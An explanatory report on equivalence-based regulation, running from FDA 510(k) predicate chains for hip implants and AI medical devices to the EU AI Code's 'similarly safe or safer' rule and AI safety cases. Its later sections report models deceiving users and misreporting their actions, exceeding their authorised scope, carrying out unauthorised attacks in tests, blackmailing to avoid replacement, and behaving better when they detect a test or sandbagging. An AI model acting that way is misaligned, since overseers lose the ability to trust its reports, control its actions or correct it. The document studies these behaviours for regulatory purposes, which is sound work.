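On 6 May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). By then, RAPS reports, more than half a million Americans had these implants. The FDA required premarket approval for them in 2016.

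### How small differences add up

Each comparison with an earlier device may permit a small increase in risk, and these increases compound over a long chain of comparisons. If every new device is riskier than its predicate by a fraction *m*, the risk after *n* steps is (1 + *m*)ⁿ times that of the first device. Twenty steps of 2% give 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, so the last device is about 49% riskier than the first.

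| Steps | Total increase at 2% a step | Total increase at 5% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 28% |
| 10 | 22% | 63% |
| 20 | 49% | 165% |
| 35 | 100% | 452% |

An increase of 2% is realistic for metal-on-metal hips. A study in *The Lancet* found that their failure rate rose by 2% for each extra millimetre of size, as RAPS reported. In a chain of twenty hips, each a millimetre larger than its predicate, size alone would account for the 49% increase.

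No practical trial could detect a small increase in failures from one device to the next. If 3% of the old hips fail within five years and 3.06% of the new ones do, researchers would need about 1.3 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) puts the number of total hip replacements in the United States at 327,000 a year, so the trial would need all of them for about eight years. After twenty such increases, the failure rate would be nearly 4.5%, and comparing that device with the original would need only about 2,600 patients in each group. A regulator could therefore control drift by also requiring a comparison with a fixed earlier device whose record is well known.

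These figures describe a single line of descent, but the ASR XL's ancestors formed a branching family of balls, cups and stems, so the 95 devices were not 95 successive steps. Devices can also become safer from one generation to the next, because manufacturers correct known faults and surgeons avoid products with bad reputations. But the 510(k) standard doesn't ensure that these improvements outweigh the small increases in risk. The French rule for trams at least requires designers to account for advances in engineering practice.

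A chain of clearances can also change the kind of risk a device poses. One manufacturer enlarges the ball of a hip implant, the next changes the metal, and a third makes the cup shallower. A reviewer may reasonably find that each change raises no new question, but nobody has to compare the final combination with the first device.

### Replace the system or choose better predicates

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) route, and in 2011 the institute's committee recommended replacing it. The committee argued that comparison with earlier devices could not reliably establish safety and effectiveness, because nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices on which the comparisons ultimately rested. It wanted a new system that would combine evidence from before and after a device goes on sale. It did not conclude that the devices already in use were generally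 unsafe.

The FDA preferred to improve the existing route, and AdvaMed, the manufacturers' main trade association, opposed replacing it. The agency published draft guidance at the end of the year, and FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011) concluded that the draft appeared to settle concerns about the future of 510(k). The final guidance contains the five steps above.

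Critics and defenders of the 510(k) route both cited recalls. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 (71%) of the 113 recalls the FDA considered most serious between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k). Defenders cited the law professor Ralph Hall, who calculated that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions had not led to such a recall. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of recalls and the second is a share of submissions.

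Recall figures do not settle whether clearing devices by comparison works. Most devices that the FDA reviews go through 510(k), so most recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if the review were excellent. The overall recall rate of under 0.5% may be low because so many of the products carry little risk. Recall figures also include only problems that somebody has noticed, so the ASR XL would have counted as a success in 2008.

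The FDA has since tried to steer manufacturers towards better predicates. In draft guidance from September 2023, it recommended choosing a predicate that meets these conditions:

- The manufacturer used well-established methods to test it.
- It continues to perform as safely and as well as expected.
- It has no unresolved safety problems from its design or use.
- No recall has resulted from its design.

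Unlike the railway's conditions for a reference system, these are only recommendations, so a manufacturer could still legally choose a poor predicate.

They also do nothing about devices already on sale. Applied Radiology's *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* objects that when the FDA orders a predicate off the market, the devices cleared by comparison with it can stay. Withdrawing them all automatically would go too far, because a later device may not share the fault. If a pump's battery catches fire, a later pump cleared by comparison with it may be safe if it uses a different battery. But the FDA would have good reason to check which later devices use the same battery.

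### Europe's three kinds of equivalence

European manufacturers can also rely on equivalence, but for a different purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, a manufacturer must evaluate clinical data for its device. It may use data from another device if the two are equivalent in all three of these respects:

- **Technical:** they have similar designs, specifications and principles of operation, and people use them under similar conditions.
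- **Biological:** the same materials touch the same tissues or body fluids, in a similar way and for a similar time.
- **Clinical:** they treat the same condition, at a similar stage, at the same place in the body and in similar patients.

Any remaining differences must not be clinically significant. The coated knee in the FDA's example would probably fail the biological criterion, because its coating is not the same material as the predicate's. In the United States, the manufacturer could make up for that difference with laboratory data, but in the EU it could not use the older knee's clinical data as though they came from the new one.

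The manufacturer also needs access to those data. For an implant or other high-risk device made by a competitor, the regulation requires a contract giving full, continuing access to the competitor's technical file. An equivalence claim in the EU therefore transfers clinical evidence, which the manufacturer must be able to examine. The United States largely transfers the earlier decision instead, because a manufacturer there can rely on a previous clearance even if no clinical data supported it.

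Few companies are likely to help a competitor by signing such a contract, so a small manufacturer may have to run a new study for a modest improvement, and patients might wait longer for a better device. Europe's earlier, looser rules on equivalence did not keep the ASR out of English and Welsh hospitals.

### AI devices whose predicates had no AI

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553, or 96%, came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. More than three-quarters are for radiology, where a program might mark a possible tumour on a scan or move an urgent case to the top of the queue.

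*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter and colleagues, 2023) maps the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices had a first-generation predicate without AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains of predicates, particularly in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern.

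In a hypothetical chain of devices, the first product lets a radiologist measure a spot on a lung scan by hand. The second measures the spot automatically, the third finds spots itself, and the fourth decides which patients a radiologist should see first. The third product can miss a spot, a risk the first did not have because the radiologist had already found the spot before measuring it. A program trained on scans from one manufacturer's machines may also perform worse on another's, and a record of manual measurements would not show this.

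Predicates without AI remain common. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Manufacturers had used 141 different devices as main predicates, and 50 of those had no AI. Half of the predicates had been on the market for no more than about 2.2 years, so most of the new devices were not compared directly with products from the 1970s. But recent predicates can make a chain of comparisons longer. Covering 44 years takes twenty steps of 2.2 years each, but only four or five steps of ten years each.

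The 510(k) route is also faster, with a median review time of 151 days in the same group, compared with 372 for De Novo. A manufacturer that can find a plausible predicate therefore has a strong reason to use it, even if its product is new enough to warrant its own category.

### Few recalls and little clinical evidence

Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components. In a 2025 research letter, Branden Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to recall records and counted 182 recalls of 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that hospitals sometimes find faults that the manufacturers' testing missed. But the 890 devices without a recall may not all be reliable. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may discover the cancer a year later without connecting it to the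 software.

Public evidence about how well the devices work is limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and reports that the FDA's public summaries described a study for only 368 of them. Six of those studies were randomised trials. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy) in 29% of the summaries for 2024. Only 15.5% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients tested.

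These figures show how little an outside doctor can check, but not how much testing the manufacturers did, because a summary may leave out data that FDA reviewers saw. A hospital that mostly treats children or older people cannot tell from most summaries whether the program would work as well for its patients.

Equivalence to a predicate also does not establish that competing devices give comparable measurements, according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries. Two programs could both be close enough to the same predicate to be cleared but err in opposite directions. If one measures 10% too high and the other 10% too low, a patient who moves from a hospital using the first to one using the second could appear to improve by 18% without any change in the arteries.

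Clearance also does not establish that patients benefit. The same review reports that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2% of 1,016 AI devices. Many useful tools do not need a trial of their effect on survival. Accurate measurement may be enough for a program that measures a bone, but a program that decides who gets an urgent scan needs stronger evidence because its mistakes can delay treatment.

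### Generative AI without an obvious predicate

Mesko reported in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service had earlier reached the same conclusion, more cautiously, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But UpDoc (2026) had already announced in June that the FDA had cleared its software, which it called the first FDA-cleared medical device to use patient-facing large language models. The company says the software can adjust a patient's insulin within limits a doctor has approved.

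UpDoc has a commercial interest in being first, but a false claim of clearance would be easy to expose. The accounts may differ because they define a generative AI device differently, or because the cleared function is narrower than the product. If the clearance relied on a predicate, the choice of predicate matters, because an ordinary insulin calculator could be a good reference for whether the software calculates the right dose but not for whether it understands a patient's vague description of a meal.

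In March and June 2026, two tools that draft reports on chest X-rays received the FDA's "Breakthrough" designation, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation gives their developers more help from the agency but does not allow them to sell the tools.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. One difficulty arises at the second step of the 510(k) comparison, because a generative system can accept almost any question and its manufacturer therefore cannot easily confine it to one intended use, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* explains. A chatbot cleared to explain test results might also answer a patient who asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

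The FDA suggested assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. A manufacturer would first test its system on standard tasks, then confirm its performance in clinical use. Expectations would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. This would assess competence directly, and a manufacturer could do it even without a suitable predicate. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be easier to justify for a tool whose mistakes a doctor can catch than for one that changes prescriptions by itself.

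Many medical products may share an underlying model, which could face a similar comparison rule under the EU's code for general-purpose AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA asked about using master files for these models. A master file works much like a nuclear topical report, except that the supplier's information stays confidential. Each manufacturer citing the file would still have to show that the model suited its own patients and task.

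The FDA's paper is not guidance, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency left open whether the paper's ideas would fit existing law. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

### Approving changes in advance

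AI software can change much more often than a hip implant. A manufacturer that retrains a program may need another 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identifies eight AI products for detecting or diagnosing disease whose manufacturers had returned to the FDA with improved versions. Repeated submissions take time, and they can allow drift if the manufacturer compares each version only with the last.

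In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve and how it will control the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The device must keep its intended use, and if it was cleared through 510(k), it must remain equivalent to its predicate.

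Suppose a program finds 90% of the tumours in a test set, and reviewers accept any new version whose detection rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. After five updates, the rate could fall to 85% even though every version passed its comparison. A change plan can prevent this drift by requiring every version to find at least 90%.

The FDA applies a related safeguard when another manufacturer uses a device with a change plan as its predicate. That manufacturer must compare its product with the device as it was before the planned changes, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. A later version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version itself.

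Manufacturers have been slow to use change plans, which Almarie and colleagues found for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A plan requires a manufacturer to predict its own updates, and adding scans from a new type of machine is easier to predict than replacing the whole model.

A fixed standard can also become less reliable if the developers test every version on the same 500 scans, because they may gradually choose changes that happen to suit those scans. The score could stay at 90% while performance on new patients falls. To prevent this, a plan can require new test cases for each update, from several hospitals and from the patient groups for which the earlier version made the most mistakes.

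## New AI models compared with earlier models

A change plan suits a program with one medical task, because its manufacturer can say in advance what the next version has to achieve. Developers of general-purpose AI models release new versions quickly and often can't predict everything that will change. Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. Repeating every safety test for every release would be slow, so developers have good reason to rely on what they learned about an earlier model.

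### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a rule for comparing new AI models with earlier ones. Developers who choose to follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The rule is in the safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

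The Code covers "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely because a model is so capable. Every developer must consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model.

A model can be a safe reference model for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report on the model.
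2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
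2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

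Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and then trains a small one to imitate it. The small model knows less biology, so the large one may be a good reference for biological risk. But if the developer has also given the small model tools for working unattended overnight, which the large one never had, the small model needs its own assessment for the risk of losing control. The small model may also have learned the large model's knowledge better than its habit of refusing dangerous requests, which could make it more dangerous even though it is less capable.

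A developer who shows that a model is similarly safe or safer no longer has to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate it for that risk before release
- give outside evaluators free access to it for that risk after release
- update its report for the AI Office every six months, if the comparison holds for every risk the developer has identified
- publish a summary of that report.

These savings are substantial, since Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. There are few qualified evaluators, so it makes sense for them to focus on models that could bring new dangers. The developer still has to identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition.

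### Which models can serve as references

Any model sold before the Code's publication meets the first condition, even if nobody ever assessed it fully. American medical device law made a similar concession to products sold before 1976. The concession matters less here because a new model must not score noticeably higher than its reference. A developer therefore can't use a model from early 2025 as the reference for a much more capable one from late 2026. It could use the older model as the reference for a small model that has matching scores and is planned for millions of phones, but it would then have to consider whether the wider distribution creates a new route to harm.

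For newer references, the AI Office only needs to have received the report. The developer itself decides that the reference is acceptable, so relying on that decision later does not mean relying on a regulator's approval.

The second condition mostly limits developers to comparisons with their own models. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds). Anyone can download an open model's parameters, but these may not be enough if its maker has kept the training data or test results secret. A rival's closed model will almost never qualify. This rules out the easiest version of the argument, that a company's product is no worse than a competitor's.

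It is less clear whether a model that passed by comparison can become the reference for the next. If it can, small increases in risk could add up from one model to the next, as they can with medical devices. The Code requires a newer reference to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere describes models that pass by comparison as having skipped or reduced parts of it. The natural reading is that such a model cannot be a reference until its developer completes those parts. But a developer could argue that skipping a step with permission still counts as completing the process, so it would help if the AI Office settled the question.

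If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped. This is better than the American rule for medical devices, which can stay on sale without a new comparison when the FDA withdraws their predicate. Six months is still a long time for a company that releases three models in one month. The developer must still restrict or withdraw a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable during that time, but only after someone discovers that they are. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such incidents could provide the reasonable grounds for doubt that would disqualify a reference model.

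### What equal scores on 200 questions show

Suppose the benchmark for biological risk has 200 questions, and the old and new models each answer 120 correctly, or 60%. The scores are equal, but 200 questions are only a sample of what someone planning an attack might ask. If the models' answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.096

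The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the new model could be nearly 10 points better than the old one at such questions. If the new model had answered 125 correctly, the difference would be 2.5 points, with a range from 7 points worse to 12 points better. That difference would not be statistically significant, but this would not show that the models were equivalent.

Treating "no significant difference" as a pass also makes it easier for a model to pass if its developer tests it less. With only 50 questions, the margin of error grows to about 19 points, so a new model could score 15 points higher without the difference being significant.

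Drug researchers avoid this problem with non-inferiority testing. Before a trial, they decide how much worse a new drug could be than the existing one and still be acceptable. They approve the claim only if the trial rules out anything worse than that. For dangerous abilities a higher score is the bad outcome, so an AI developer would do the following:

1. Fix the largest increase in score, *M*, that would not materially raise the risk.
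2. Test both models and calculate the difference, new minus old.
3. Calculate the upper end of the uncertainty around that difference, usually with 95% confidence.
4. Treat the new model as no more capable only if this upper end is below *M*.

If *M* is 3 points, two equal scores on 200 questions are not enough to pass, because the upper end of the confidence interval is about 8 points. This table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when the two models are equally capable. The last column assumes that both models answer the same questions and that exactly one is right on 10% of them. Comparing the models question by question then removes much of the noise.

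| Tolerable increase | Questions, answers independent | Questions, same set and 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 | 60 |
| 5 points | 1,190 | 250 |
| 3 points | 3,300 | 690 |
| 1 point | 29,700 | 6,200 |

Most of these numbers are feasible for an automated benchmark, but less so if an expert has to write and check each question. A small test is harder to pass under this method, so the developer has a reason to test properly.

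The Code's phrase "within a negligible margin of error" is compatible with either approach. It could mean that the error must be negligible, which would require thousands of questions, or that differences within the margin of error do not count. Samwald and colleagues also tell developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which favours the first reading, but they give no number. Some tolerance is unavoidable because, if two equally capable models took ten independent benchmarks and never tied, the new one would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring lower on all ten.

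Choosing *M* is harder than calculating with it, because a score doesn't measure risk. An increase of three percentage points on a 200-question test means six more correct answers. That increase may be harmless if the six questions cover facts found in any textbook, but it may not be if they cover the step at which amateurs usually fail. Equal scores also mean little if the test is too easy, because two models that both score 99% may differ greatly on harder problems.

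### When developers test again

Developers had their own rules for deciding when a new model needed a full set of tests. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it used in 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or if six months' worth of further training and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was required, although the company could still choose to do it.

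Each new model was compared with the last model to be fully assessed, rather than with its immediate predecessor, which limits drift. If each version represents 1.5 times as much effective compute as the one before, no single step comes near the fourfold threshold for a new assessment. But the fourth new version represents about five times as much as the starting point, so it triggers one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applied to every frontier model the company planned to release. It called for evaluating smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly large increase in abilities. It also covered changes in how people could use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, if these meant the earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for another risk assessment of a later version if it had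 meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Neither company gave a figure like Anthropic's factor of four. This left more to judgement but made it easier to respond to a change that a formula would miss.

Under all three rules, whether to test again depended mainly on a model's capability. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main worry is the information a model can provide. It works less well for the risk of losing control of a model, because a little extra training can change how a model behaves without making it much more capable. The Code is broader, requiring a developer to update its report if a model's tendencies change materially, or if the model gains new tools or more computing time per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

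Developers also have to run quick, often automated tests throughout a model's life, at points they define by time, computing power or stage of development, and investigate further if the results warrant it. They do not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so they can reuse part of an earlier report if they can say which parts still apply. One report may cover several models if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template for company safety frameworks that includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

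### "No worse than what is already available"

A company may admit that its model is dangerous but argue that releasing it would make little difference because people can already get the same help elsewhere. This is an argument from marginal risk, the additional risk that one more model creates. It resembles an equivalence argument, but the company compares its model with whatever is already on the market, even if no one has judged that acceptable.

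The argument is strongest when the alternative is a perfect substitute. Under the Code, a developer does not have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, because the better one is freely available and can never be withdrawn. As better open models appear, more closed models will qualify for this exemption. That is sensible for theft, but it does not establish that the open models were safe to publish.

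The argument is much weaker for a model with safeguards. Suppose ten companies each have a model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. Each company can truthfully say that its model is no worse than the others, but if refusals are independent, someone who tries all ten has nearly a 10% chance of getting help from at least one, compared with 1% for a single model.

The baseline also keeps rising unless somebody withdraws a model or holds the baseline fixed. Once a company has released a slightly more dangerous model, its competitors can treat that model as already available and release one that is slightly more dangerous still. A company may even cite a rival that lowered its standards because of the company's own earlier release.

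OpenAI's 2025 framework had a clause of this kind, under which OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These promises would slow a decline in standards but not necessarily stop it, because a standard of being slightly more careful than the least careful competitor falls whenever that competitor's standard does.

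On 17 July 2026 the EU AI Office told companies that had signed the Code that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that merely pointing to a competitor is not enough, and that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

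Digital Magazin also gives the argument for having such clauses, that a single company can hardly keep stricter standards than its competitors without losing market share. Losing market share hurts the company, but it is a safety argument only if the customers who leave would use something more dangerous, and if the company's caution would otherwise have protected them or influenced its rivals. A company that invokes the clause should also have to show that both conditions hold.

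### GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan because of its own safety tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The new model was meant to do more complicated work in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with less human help.

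Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor. In some cases the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

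Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The same persistence may have produced both the improvement and the fault, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train them with rewards for the right behaviour.

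OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra was a poor guide to whether it should release GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the two models came within weeks of each other and had similar names and purposes. If the earlier decision had carried over automatically, users would have received a model that was worse at staying within the limits they set and at telling them what it had done. OpenAI's own testing caught the problem before release. The case supports testing each version's behaviour directly, but it does not show how often successors turn out worse.

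GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have failed the EU's comparison for the risk of losing control. It was better at long tasks, so it would probably have scored higher on benchmarks of independent work, and OpenAI knew of differences in its behaviour that could increase the risk. A hypothetical version with the same faults but no new abilities could pass every benchmark of knowledge and skill. Only the condition about known differences would stop it, and a developer that had never tested whether the model reported its actions honestly would not know of any difference. The Code does require developers to search for risks and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but it would be safer to make them show that they had looked for changes in behaviour and found none that mattered.

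The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was not an ideal reference either. Before its release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often GPT-6 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that other people rely on.

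| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it attacked simulated targets even after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope, then took it anyway because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

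GPT-5.5 made no attacks in these tests, but its true rate may be above zero. If the smaller set had 50 runs, for instance, seeing no attacks would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, nearly that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is much less likely to explain the jump to 29.2%, unless there were very few runs. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they do not measure the rate for the product customers received.

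If GPT-6.1 had completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, it would have been no worse than GPT-6 Astra on this test, but whether it was acceptable would still depend on how well the safeguards worked.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI noted that awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. A model that detects that its targets are simulated might attack them more readily than real ones, but other models have behaved better when they classified their situation as a test.

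In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough that a safety test could be badly misleading if the model can tell it is a test.

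This can spoil a comparison even if both models take the same test. In an invented example, two models misbehave in 20% of the situations they think are real and in 2% of those they think are tests. The old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 60%:

- Old model: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%
- New model: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

In tests, the new model appears about half as dangerous as the earlier one, although both would behave identically in real use. In fire engineering, an error cancels out of a comparison between two buildings only if it affects both in the same way. The error here would cancel out only if both models recognised tests equally often, and newer models may well be better at recognising them.

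Benchmarks of dangerous abilities can also make a model look safer than it is. The score will be too low if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or if the tester doesn't give it the right tools or enough time. Samwald and colleagues require developers to use testing methods that minimise both problems, and they list a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. A developer who compares a new model with an earlier one should also measure how often each recognises that it is being tested, and treat any increase as a difference that needs explaining.

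Ordinary use offers better evidence because customers' requests do not look like tests. CADE reports that at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how analysing such use could complement pre-release evaluations. But this evidence is available only after people have started using the model. When a model has passed by comparison with an earlier one, the developer also no longer has to give outside evaluators free access for the risk in question, so the developer may be the only one able to notice that the comparison was wrong.

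## AI safety cases that draw on other industries

A developer can compare a new AI model with an earlier one only if the earlier one is safe enough to serve as a reference, and the most capable models may have no such predecessor. Without one, the developer has to argue that the new model is safe in its own right. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed doing this with the kind of safety case that nuclear operators and oil companies write. These proposals borrow the method of those safety cases rather than their evidence, and researchers disagree about how well the method works for AI.

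### From reactors to language models

The safety case had already moved between industries several times. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster, the railways after two fatal accidents in London in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. Each industry adopted the form of the argument but had to produce its own evidence.

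In 2024 two groups proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues asked how a developer could justify deploying a model that might cause a catastrophe, which they defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. As Habli and colleagues summarise the proposal, the developer can choose from four arguments:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
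- The model could cause one, but outside controls would prevent it.
- The model could cause one, but people can trust it not to.
- A credible AI adviser monitors the model.

The first argument is the simplest, but it fails once tests show that the model could do serious harm. None of the four arguments requires a comparison with a reference system.

Buhl and colleagues propose that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They note that deployment has many degrees. For instance, a developer may publish a model's parameters or only let customers send requests to the company's servers. A safety case for server access would be a poor precedent for publishing the parameters, because the company can block a customer who misuses the model but can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

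### Borrowing more than the name

Both groups justified safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. Clymer and colleagues, for example, noted that six British industries use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine this justification in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Its first premise is that safety-critical industries use safety cases, and its second is that these industries have useful techniques that would also work for frontier AI. If AI developers adopt none of these techniques, their safety cases share only a name with those in other industries, and the second premise is irrelevant.

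Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are close to doing this. In many proposed safety cases, the developer tests a finished model and declares it safe to deploy after finding no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft manufacturers also test their aircraft, but they mainly argue that engineers reduced the risks throughout the design. An AI developer could make the same kind of argument about earlier decisions, such as whether to change the training data to limit what a model learns about biological weapons, or whether to adopt a more capable design that makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

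Some techniques are likely to transfer better than others. A developer could easily keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what people are doing about it. The developer could also name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Mathematical proofs of correctness are less promising, because engineers have long doubted that they are practical even for software much simpler than AI systems.

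Other tools change meaning when they move from one industry to another. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels AI companies use to decide what safeguards a model needs may correspond to the safety integrity levels of industrial equipment. But an integrity level limits how often a safety function may fail, while the AI companies' levels mainly describe how dangerous a model could be. A company could install every safeguard its own rules require without knowing how often those safeguards fail.

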